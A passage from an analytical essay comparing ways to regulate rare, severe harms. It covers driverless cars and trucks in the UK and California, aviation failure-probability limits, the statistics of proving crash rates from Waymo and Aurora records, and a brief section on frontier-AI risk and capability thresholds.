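The first result concerns how well the vehicles drive, and the second concerns what happens on the roads as a whole. A fleet could achieve the first without the second if cheap rides led people to travel much more. If deaths per mile fell by 20% but miles rose by 30%, total deaths would rise by 4%.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation paper on the draft principles, treats a careful and competent driver as better than an average one, because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard. The government replied that nobody had defined one, and that a higher standard would probably delay the vehicles and the safety benefits it expects from them. The argument about delay also counts against the careful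 and competent standard the government chose. A vehicle safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one would fail that standard, even though it would save lives wherever it replaced average drivers.

The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, and crash statistics arrive too late to inform its authorisation. The draft therefore focuses on how the vehicle behaves, for instance whether it anticipates hazards and responds safely to emergency services. Officials can check this in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. Although the Act's aims concern expected harm, authorisation would rest on something closer to a driving test. Accident records are used later, in the Secretary of State's annual report on how authorised vehicles have performed.

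The paper cites accident records from the United States. The robotaxi company Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that American results would carry over to London's complex roads. The draft principles partly address this by requiring any comparison with human drivers to use similar places and circumstances, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

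Other jurisdictions also compare vehicles with human drivers, though less consistently. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, examined UN, EU, German and British rules and found that the British Act most clearly accepts that some risk will remain. A German regulation requires authorities to withdraw a vehicle's permit if they can't rule out hazards to life and limb. Taken literally, that would ban every vehicle, since nobody can rule out every hazard. But another part of the regulation allows the ordinary level of risk in local traffic.

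Britain has not yet authorised a vehicle under its test. Section 2 is not in force, and the Act forbids authorisations until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement of principles. The transport minister Simon Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, said the consultation would run until September 2026 and the statement would go to Parliament in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the full system to start in the second half of 2027.

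A separate permit scheme for passenger services, in force since 15 May 2026, allows trials without a safety driver. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but under ordinary private hire licences, which require a licensed driver in the seat. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had by then completed even the first stage of the new permit process.

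### When a lower total hides a new danger

Koopman accepts that automated vehicles should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but he thinks this is only a starting point. He asks readers to imagine that every car in the United States became autonomous tomorrow and road deaths fell from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims were children in marked school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that had just run red lights. Koopman stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. He argues that the public would not accept it, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year.

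In his second, less extreme example, wealthy people ride in robotaxis that never kill their passengers, while the risk to pedestrians triples. Vehicles killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so tripling that would mean about 22,600 deaths, still far below 40,000. Total deaths would fall, but people who can't afford the robotaxis would be in much more danger.

The first example is partly a prediction about bad publicity, and a regulator might reasonably decide that saving 30,000 lives matters more. The second raises a question of fairness that doesn't depend on publicity, because the pedestrians bear the extra risk and the passengers get the benefit.

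Driverless trucks could produce a milder version of the same problem. Of the 534 deaths on a tenth of truck miles, about 92 would be people inside the trucks and 442 would be people outside them. If the cabs were empty, driverless trucks could kill 20% more people outside the trucks, about 530, and total deaths would still fall slightly.

Supporters of expected-harm rules can reply that regulators could set a separate limit for each group instead of relying on a single total. A limit on child pedestrian deaths would rule out Koopman's first scenario. NHTSA already separately counts deaths among truck occupants, people in other vehicles, and pedestrians and cyclists, so it has much of the baseline it would need. The British draft similarly says vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

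Koopman's own proposal is close to this. He would let vehicles onto the road before they were perfect, provided they met every one of several requirements, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group. He rejects a single weighted score because a good result for one group could cancel out a bad result for another.

Separate limits also have drawbacks. Smaller groups have fewer deaths to count, so it takes longer to learn whether the vehicles meet the limit. Strict limits can also keep vehicles off the road that would save lives overall. Koopman accepts that this may mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first, and expects later improvements to reduce deaths further.

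Casualty limits miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone, so Koopman separately requires vehicles to obey the rules of the road, except where a reasonable human driver would break them. The first of the British draft principles likewise calls for vehicles to comply with traffic laws and the Highway Code.

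## The case for letting severity set the burden of proof

Some regulators would let System B's trucks run, but only if their owner showed far more than the owner of the delivery robots has to. In this mixed view, the severity ceiling determines how rare failures must be, or how much evidence the owner must provide that they are that rare, rather than whether the system is allowed.

The two demands are separate. A regulator could tell System B's owner to cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Or she could accept 1 in 1,000 but ask for evidence beyond the owner's word, such as test results and an outside review of the design.

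The evidence matters more for System B because a mistake about its trucks would stay hidden. If the robots' owner expected 100 accidents a year and the true figure was 1,000, the city would notice within weeks and could step in before the damage grew large. Suppose, though, that there is a 1% chance that the trucks' owner has misjudged them and the true chance of disaster is 1 in 10 a year. That possibility alone adds about $500,000 a year to the expected harm, as much as the owner's whole estimate.

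### How often an airliner may fail

Aviation regulators have worked this way for decades. The FAA's regulation for large aeroplanes, which it revised in 2024, sorts failures by their effects and requires worse failures to be rarer. The regulation uses phrases such as "extremely improbable", and the FAA's guidance gives numerical limits for them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same limits.

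| Class of failure | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and may injure people | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduces safety margins, or seriously injures or kills a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

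The last figure came from accident rates and an arbitrary assumption, not from a theory of acceptable risk. According to EASA's guidance, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Officials decided that new designs should do no worse, so they limited serious accidents from all system failures together to one per 10 million flight hours. They then arbitrarily assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each one per billion flight hours.

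The limits apply to each kind of failure separately, so an airliner with 300 ways to fail catastrophically could meet every limit and still reach three times the original target.

The FAA also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A manufacturer can't justify relying on one vital bolt by arguing that it will break only once in 10 billion hours. The manufacturer has to add a second bolt or change the design so that losing the first isn't fatal.

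### Accidents that kill many people

Under the airliner limits, a failure that would kill 20 people and one that would kill 300 can both count as catastrophic and face the same limit. Regulators of chemical plants and other dangerous sites have used a formula that keeps tightening as the death toll rises:

F ≤ C/N^a

N is a number of deaths, and F is the yearly frequency allowed for accidents that kill N or more people. The constant C sets how strict the rule is overall, and the exponent a sets how quickly it tightens as deaths increase. If a is 1, an accident 100 times larger must be 100 times rarer. If a is 2, it must be 10,000 times rarer.

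For industrial sites with dangerous substances, the Netherlands used an exponent of 2, set C at 0.001, and started the line at 10 deaths. The table compares that limit with a line that starts at the same point but has an exponent of 1.

| Deaths in one accident | Limit per year if a = 1 | Dutch limit per year (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
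| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gave a single point instead of a line. In 2001 it said that an accident killing 50 or more people should not be expected more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts often extend that point into a line with an exponent of 1, which gives a limit of 1 in 500,000 a year for 5,000 deaths.

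Setting the exponent to 1 is close to regulating by expected harm. If a site used its whole allowance, accidents killing between 10 and 100 people would cause as many deaths a year, on average, as accidents killing between 100 and 1,000. With an exponent of 2, the larger accidents could cause only a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones.

The choice of exponent determines whether System B passes. The formula works for dollars as well as deaths, so a regulator could draw a line through System A's record of 100 accidents a year at $10,000 each. System B's disaster is 50,000 times larger. With an exponent of 1, B's limit would be 1 disaster in 500 years, and the owner's estimate of 1 in 1,000 years would pass. With an exponent of 2, the limit would be 1 in 25 million years, and the owner's estimate would exceed it by a factor of 25,000.

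Supporters of a steeper line argue that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community, which a death count leaves out. Supporters of expected-harm rules, who count every death equally, reply that a steep line can make a site owner spend far more to prevent a death in a large accident than in a small one, when the same money might have saved more people elsewhere. I think neither side can settle the exponent with accident data, since it reflects how much worse people think a disaster is than the same number of deaths in small accidents.

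The Dutch treated their line as a guide. A local authority could approve a site that exceeded it, but had to justify the decision. The binding limit was a yearly risk of 1 in 1 million to any one person living nearby. The Netherlands moved further from the formula in 2024, when a new planning law required authorities to consider protective measures in marked zones around dangerous sites.

### California's rules for driverless trucks

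California recently adopted a version of the mixed view in its rules for driverless vehicles. Its 2018 rules banned autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from public roads. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to keep heavy driverless trucks out of the state (Mishra, 2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the 2018 ban on 28 April 2026, in rules it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026).

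A manufacturer must now go through three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. It has to complete a minimum number of test miles in each of the first two stages before moving on. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires ten times as many test miles for heavy vehicles.

| | Low-speed vehicles | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles (10,001 pounds or more) |
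|---|---|---|---|
| Miles with a safety driver | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Miles without a driver | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Further miles to make a major change to a deployment permit | 10,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 |

Of the 500,000 test miles required at each stage, makers of heavy vehicles can drive up to 400,000 in other states if the roads and conditions are comparable and they send California the same reports. The law firm Covington (2026) calculates that a heavy vehicle needs at least 1 million test miles before driverless commercial deployment, 200,000 of them in California. Companies can be paid for hauling freight during testing. Light vehicles must complete all their required miles in California because they will use complicated city streets such as San Francisco's.

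The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) bases the 500,000 miles for trucks on how far truck fleets had already driven in tests elsewhere, and on trucks' longer routes and higher speeds. The figure for light vehicles, a tenth as large, comes from companies that had already won driverless permits. These reasons fit only partly with the idea that severity set the burden of proof. Higher speeds do make crashes worse, but the department didn't cite the greater damage a heavier truck can do, or calculate how much rarer a truck's crashes ought to be.

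Besides logging the required miles, manufacturers must describe a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. It must cover at least 14 areas, including cybersecurity and how the company responds to crashes, and the department can ask outside experts to review it. Before approving deployment, officials must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington notes that the rules don't define the phrase, so a manufacturer knows how many miles it must log but not how safe the truck must prove to be.

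#### Slow roads and dangerous cargo

Driverless heavy vehicles also can't use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between freight hubs, warehouses, fuel stations or other non-residential sites. The department wanted to keep trucks out of places it considers complex to drive in, such as residential neighbourhoods and school zones.

The California DMV's first proposal was stricter. It would have allowed trucks on slow roads only for the shortest trip to a freeway and required manufacturers to submit every route in advance. Companies objected that route lists would be a burden to maintain as their fleets grew, and the department dropped them, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

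The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* bars autonomous vehicles from carrying some loads, no matter how much testing they have undergone: hazardous materials that require a placard, bulk liquids that require a tank endorsement on the driver's licence, and oversize loads. It also bars household movers. The bulk-liquid rule excludes milk tankers as well as petrol tankers, which the hazardous-materials rule already excludes.

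The department originally proposed to ban commercial vehicles from carrying any hazardous materials. Commenters pointed out that this covered much more than explosives and fuel, and the department narrowed the ban to placarded loads so that trucks could still deliver household cleaning products.

This ban is a worst-case rule, because a manufacturer with 10 million clean miles still can't haul explosives. Under the mixed view, that manufacturer would need to provide more evidence than one hauling lettuce. But the department described the cargo bans as initial and said it might revisit them as the technology progresses.

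#### Small buses and insurance

The first proposal also barred heavy autonomous passenger vehicles, even when empty. The stated reason was that passenger vehicles don't need the freight permit that brings a company's terminals under state inspection. Local transport agencies, accessibility advocates and makers of autonomous shuttles asked for an exception.

The final rules allow buses with a weight rating under 14,001 pounds, designed for no more than 15 people, if a public body or a private university runs them or is a partner in running them. The California Highway Patrol inspects these buses every year, and manufacturers have 30 business days to send its inspection reports to the department. The buses are also exempt from the slow-road limit.

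If severity alone set the burden, this exception would be hard to explain. A crash could injure 15 people inside the bus, while a driverless freight truck may have nobody on board. The department seems to have relied on inspections and public partners to make a crash less likely.

The insurance requirement doesn't increase with severity either. Every manufacturer must show that it could pay $5 million in damages before testing, whether the vehicle is a small car or an 80,000-pound truck. If California allowed System B's trucks, $5 million would cover 1% of a $500 million disaster. The rules therefore leave most of the judgment-proof problem unsolved for the largest accidents.

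The first heavy-truck permits came quickly, and Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive them, Lockridge (2026) reported in August in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*. By September, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver behind the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, 2026). The Teamsters union has sued the department and wants the rules repealed, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

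### Thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have no accident record for the harms they worry about most, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two ways to decide when a frontier model is too dangerous.

A *risk threshold* is the level above which a risk is unacceptable. For example, a company might say that its model must not raise the chance of criminals causing $1 billion of damage by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A *capability threshold* is an ability that means a model needs stronger safeguards, such as being able to guide a person with little training through making a known biological weapon.

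Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself, but that nobody could yet estimate the risks reliably enough to depend on them. They recommended that companies choose risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They hoped risk thresholds would guide decisions more directly as estimates improved, and thought regulators should eventually set them.

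Capability thresholds became the usual method. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before OpenAI releases a model that has reached the "High" capability level, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability levels, and the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one.

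Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an especially clear example of severity setting the burden of proof. Anthropic applied its stricter protections even though it hadn't established that the model could give significant help to someone making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It did so because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Uncertainty about a minor harm would hardly have justified the expense.

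Laws and codes now push developers in the same direction. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they use thresholds to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define risk tiers based at least partly on capabilities and to say which tiers they consider acceptable.

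Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, partly because a pause by one company might leave less careful companies in the lead. Anthropic also began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, given their capabilities and safeguards.

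The risk reports are a step towards the direct judgments of risk that Koessler and colleagues hoped for. But the frameworks generally have no equivalent of the airliner limit, so a reader can see that a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, but not how unlikely a catastrophe has to be.

### When nobody can observe the failure rate

A regulator can't check a failure rate of one per billion flight hours before approving an aircraft. One aeroplane would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, but test programmes usually last a few thousand. Similarly, even a million test miles show very little about how often driverless trucks will cause a fatal crash.

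Because a regulator can't observe the result, approval has to rest on evidence about the design and the process that produced it. Critics can say this makes the precise-looking limits misleading, because the applicant chooses many of the assumptions behind its calculations and the regulator has to trust them.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of rating a hazard on the assumption that people will correct it. The plane's flight-control software could push the nose down repeatedly after a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

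Underestimating severity is a particular problem for the mixed view, in which the severity class determines how much evidence a company owes. A company that makes this mistake also owes less of the evidence that could have exposed it. Companies save money by choosing a lower class, so the regulator needs to examine the classification at least as closely as the calculations based on it.

Supporters of the mixed view reply that engineers can measure the failure rates of an aircraft's parts even though they can't measure the rate for the whole aircraft. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, and laboratory tests and service records confirm that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both computers will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is a tenth of the rate the limit allows.

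The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the two computers fail independently. If 1% of the failures came from a shared cause, such as a power fault that disables both, the computers would fail together about once in 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the limit allows. An inspector can check whether the computers use separate power supplies and wiring, and whether different teams wrote their software. These checks don't prove the failure rate, but they can rule out known ways for the calculation to be wrong.

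Aviation regulators have mostly stopped asking for a probability of software failure and instead require more work when a failure would be more severe. Under DO-178C, the industry standard that the FAA accepts, the severity of a possible failure determines the software's level. Developers must meet 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects. Severity directly sets the amount of evidence required, much as it does in the Pentagon's software table.

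Regulators also keep learning after approval. A fleet of 5,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year completes 15 million hours annually. That isn't enough to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours, but it would quickly reveal a failure that happened once in a million hours, and regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. California has copied part of this approach by requiring autonomous vehicle companies to report crashes, system failures and vehicles that get stuck in traffic. The drawback is that people may die before regulators detect a problem.

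The reply works better for airliners than for AI models. An airliner has parts with known failure rates, and designers can arrange them so that no single failure is fatal. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical values adjusted in training, and developers can't trace each one to a written requirement as DO-178C expects for code. They can test the model and add independent safeguards, such as filters and human review, but an attacker may look for a single trick that defeats several at once.

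Under the mixed view, a regulator must then refuse any system whose owner can't supply the evidence, so the burden of proof can amount to a ban on the most dangerous systems. Unlike under a ceiling rule, the owner can end the ban by finding better evidence. System B's owner could separate the explosives into smaller packages that don't set one another off, show in tests that the packaging works, and return with a smaller worst case and a stronger argument that it is rare.

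## Whether accident rates can be known in time

Expected-harm rules require an accident rate for every system, and the mixed view requires at least some evidence of one. Both require waiting until a system has been used enough to provide this evidence. Whether the wait is acceptable depends on how many accidents happen before the rate becomes clear and how severe they are.

### How many clean miles prove a rate

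Suppose a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. A regulator who sees n clean miles can rule out the rate r with 95% confidence if a fleet with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of such a record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the distance:

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

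Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to American roads, where crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate was lower. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That distance is a minimum, because any death during the test would increase it. Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. For a fleet as deadly as human drivers, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on the market.

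Frequent harms are much easier to measure than rare ones. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that autonomous vehicles have a lower rate.

The formula also works for years. System B's owner would need about 3,000 clean years to support the 1-in-1,000 figure, which a hundred identical fleets could accumulate together in 30 years. Ten clean years would not rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 50, because trucks with that risk would still have an 82% chance of such a record (0.98^10).

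The harm done while waiting for accident data also differs. A robotaxi fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would kill about three people in 275 million miles, about as many as human drivers would have killed. A fleet ten times as deadly would kill three people within about 28 million miles. With System B, the first sign of a mistake would be a $500 million explosion.

One objection to the calculation is that nobody judges a vehicle by its miles alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that no company would develop a car without taking precautions that give some confidence before it drives anywhere, so the useful question is how much the miles add to that confidence. Suppose a regulator thinks a fleet's death rate is either a fifth or twice that of human drivers. If she starts 50% sure of the lower rate, 100 million miles without a death should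 make her about 88% sure. If she starts at 90%, she should end up above 98%.

This makes an accident-free record more useful only if the starting estimate is right, and that record can't be used to check the estimate. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

Waymo has the largest published record of driving without a human at the wheel. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles by the end of June 2026. The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the fleet drove about 100 million miles in six months.

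The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways because the cars didn't yet use them.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
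| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas |
| Crashes a person would report to police | Not among the headline results | 68% fewer (60% to 75%) |
| Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer (79% to 85%) | 81% fewer (68% to 89%) |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer (85% to 99%) | No separate result |
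| Crashes with a death | No separate result, because of too few miles | None, with about one expected |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Those in the Waymo column are calculated from crash counts. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58.

The main difficulty in both comparisons is that robotaxi companies have had to report even slight contact, while human drivers often don't call the police. Waymo raises the human count, assuming that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead read the company reports on 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, counting doubtful cases against the robotaxis. Insurance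 claims offer another check. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars.

The agreement makes it hard to explain away the drop in injuries, but some details make the comparison less clean:

- Both comparisons rely on mileage that Waymo publishes about itself.
- About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues kept were empty, so fewer people were there to get hurt.
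- Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Boing Boing (2025) relayed a local investigation in Arizona that found at least one crash where a confused Waymo led other vehicles to collide.
- Some categories are still tiny. For crashes with cyclists, the estimate of Teoh and colleagues was 19% above the human rate, but it rested on three crashes and the interval ran from 62% below to 269% above.

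The larger record has since settled the question about cyclists, with 9 injury crashes where 65 were expected. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types at 56.7 million miles.

Many of the remaining crashes have little to do with how the robotaxi drives. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, the type that has fallen least, and in the IIHS data the Waymo was usually in front. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

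None of this extends to other companies. Cruise ended driverless service in October 2023, after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough for a police report, against 18% of Waymo's, but they couldn't compare the two companies' crash rates because no federal rule requires companies to report mileage and only Waymo had published enough of it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types.

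### What it shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car. At the IIHS rate, Waymo's cars would have been in roughly six fatal crashes by June 2026.

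Waymo's cars seem to have been in two fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area reported the first, a pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025. In the second, in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit an empty Waymo and another driver then struck him. On a marketing page, the law firm Reyes Law counts the Tempe death as the only one in the federal crash data between June 2025 and July 2026.

A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The human rate may also be too high a benchmark, because fast roads are deadlier and nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

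Each further death lengthens the distance Waymo needs.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 285 million |
| 3 | 351 million |

At the end of June, Waymo was probably weeks away from the target of 285 million miles. In August, a Waymo was in a third fatal crash, in Dallas. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that the robotaxi was not at fault. The human benchmark includes crashes regardless of fault, so this crash must be counted too, which raised the target to about 351 million miles.

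At its recent pace the fleet could cover that distance within months. Kalra and Paddock were right that test-driving couldn't settle the question before release, but a company can come close to settling it about six years after release if cities let it run a large fleet in the meantime.

### How far driverless trucks have driven

Driverless heavy trucks have covered few miles so far. Aurora, one of the leading American developers, passed 100,000 driverless miles in October 2025 and 250,000 by January 2026, according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and the one before it. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) put the total at 440,000 miles in June. That is about one six-hundredth of both the distance Waymo has covered and the 275 million clean miles in the formula.

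A record of 440,000 miles is too short to establish even an ordinary crash rate. An American vehicle averages about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, so an average driver has roughly a 23% chance of covering that distance without one. The chance would be higher on the long motorway routes that Aurora uses, where crashes are less frequent.

Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) claimed a "perfect driverless safety record", meaning no collisions that Aurora attributed to its own system. Human crash rates include collisions that were someone else's fault, so they can't be compared with Aurora's record.

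Aurora hoped to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. If each drove 100,000 miles a year, a fleet of 200 would need about 14 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 10,000 would need just over three months. A regulator who wanted proof about deaths before allowing a large fleet could therefore wait more than a decade for evidence that the large fleet would produce in months.

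### When the system or the road changes

All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. Koopman argues that every update is a reason to doubt an old record, and this applies to Aurora. In July 2026 the company announced new hardware and software on a new truck platform (*Aurora Announces Second Quarter 2026 Results*, 2026), so its 440,000 miles are mostly evidence about the previous version.

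Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware releases. It explains that splitting them would leave too few miles in each group to draw conclusions, and that researchers also pool data on older technology such as automatic emergency braking, often across several manufacturers. It relies on tests before each release to show that the new version is safe. The pooled figures show that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers so far, but they could fail to reveal a dangerous new version for a while.

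How long a harmful update could go unnoticed depends on the kind of harm. Waymo's cars drive about 17 million miles a month and have around 11 injury crashes in that time. If an update doubled that number, anyone checking the monthly count would probably notice. If an update made the cars as deadly as human drivers, they would have a fatal crash about once every three months. One or two of those could easily be bad luck, so the company might need a year or more to be sure. By then it would probably have released another update.

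Moving to a new place causes a similar problem, though Waymo's own figures are somewhat reassuring. Across its cities, the injury crash rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Its record in one city was therefore a fair guide to its record in the next. But these cities have little or no snow, and the published comparison still leaves out motorways.

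Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Counting smaller failures instead

If deaths are too rare to give a reliable rate, a regulator might count more frequent failures that have the same causes. California tried this for years by requiring companies to report disengagements, the occasions when an autonomous vehicle left autonomous mode during testing.

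The California DMV removed the reporting requirement in its 2026 rules because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". They covered every deactivation, including routine ones and those where a test driver took over as a precaution. A company whose drivers took over at the first sign of trouble would therefore look worse than one whose drivers waited, and could improve its figure by telling them to wait longer.

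Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if it happened because a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know. Stakeholders had asked for the change, partly to avoid reporting events unrelated to safety. The new count will depend on how companies decide whether a driver reacted to a system failure or was just being careful.

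Safety managers have a much older version of the same idea. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. This ratio became known as the accident triangle. Managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion, and that a site with few small accidents was safe.

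The evidence for a fixed ratio is poor. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011, reported that nobody could find the records behind the figures. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had relied on the site's low rate of personal injuries, which did not accurately reflect the danger. Slips and falls have different causes from an overfilled tower of petrol, so a campaign against them does little to prevent an explosion.

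Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared American airlines in the 1990s and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths.

A weaker version of the triangle has better support. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 mining sites in the United States and found that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. Sites with poor safety practices may well have more accidents of every size. The finding can help an inspector decide which mine to visit, but it doesn't give her the probability of a disaster.

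The ratio of injury crashes to serious ones depends heavily on who is driving. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 18 injury crashes for each crash with a serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars have had about 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, but there were three, so the estimate would have overstated the danger. Small accidents could not be used to predict System B's serious ones at all, since its trucks never have small accidents.

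Small accidents are most useful as a warning when they have the same cause as large ones. A robotaxi that often brakes too late will bump many cars and eventually kill someone, so its minor collisions are worth counting.

### Case lists for AI agents

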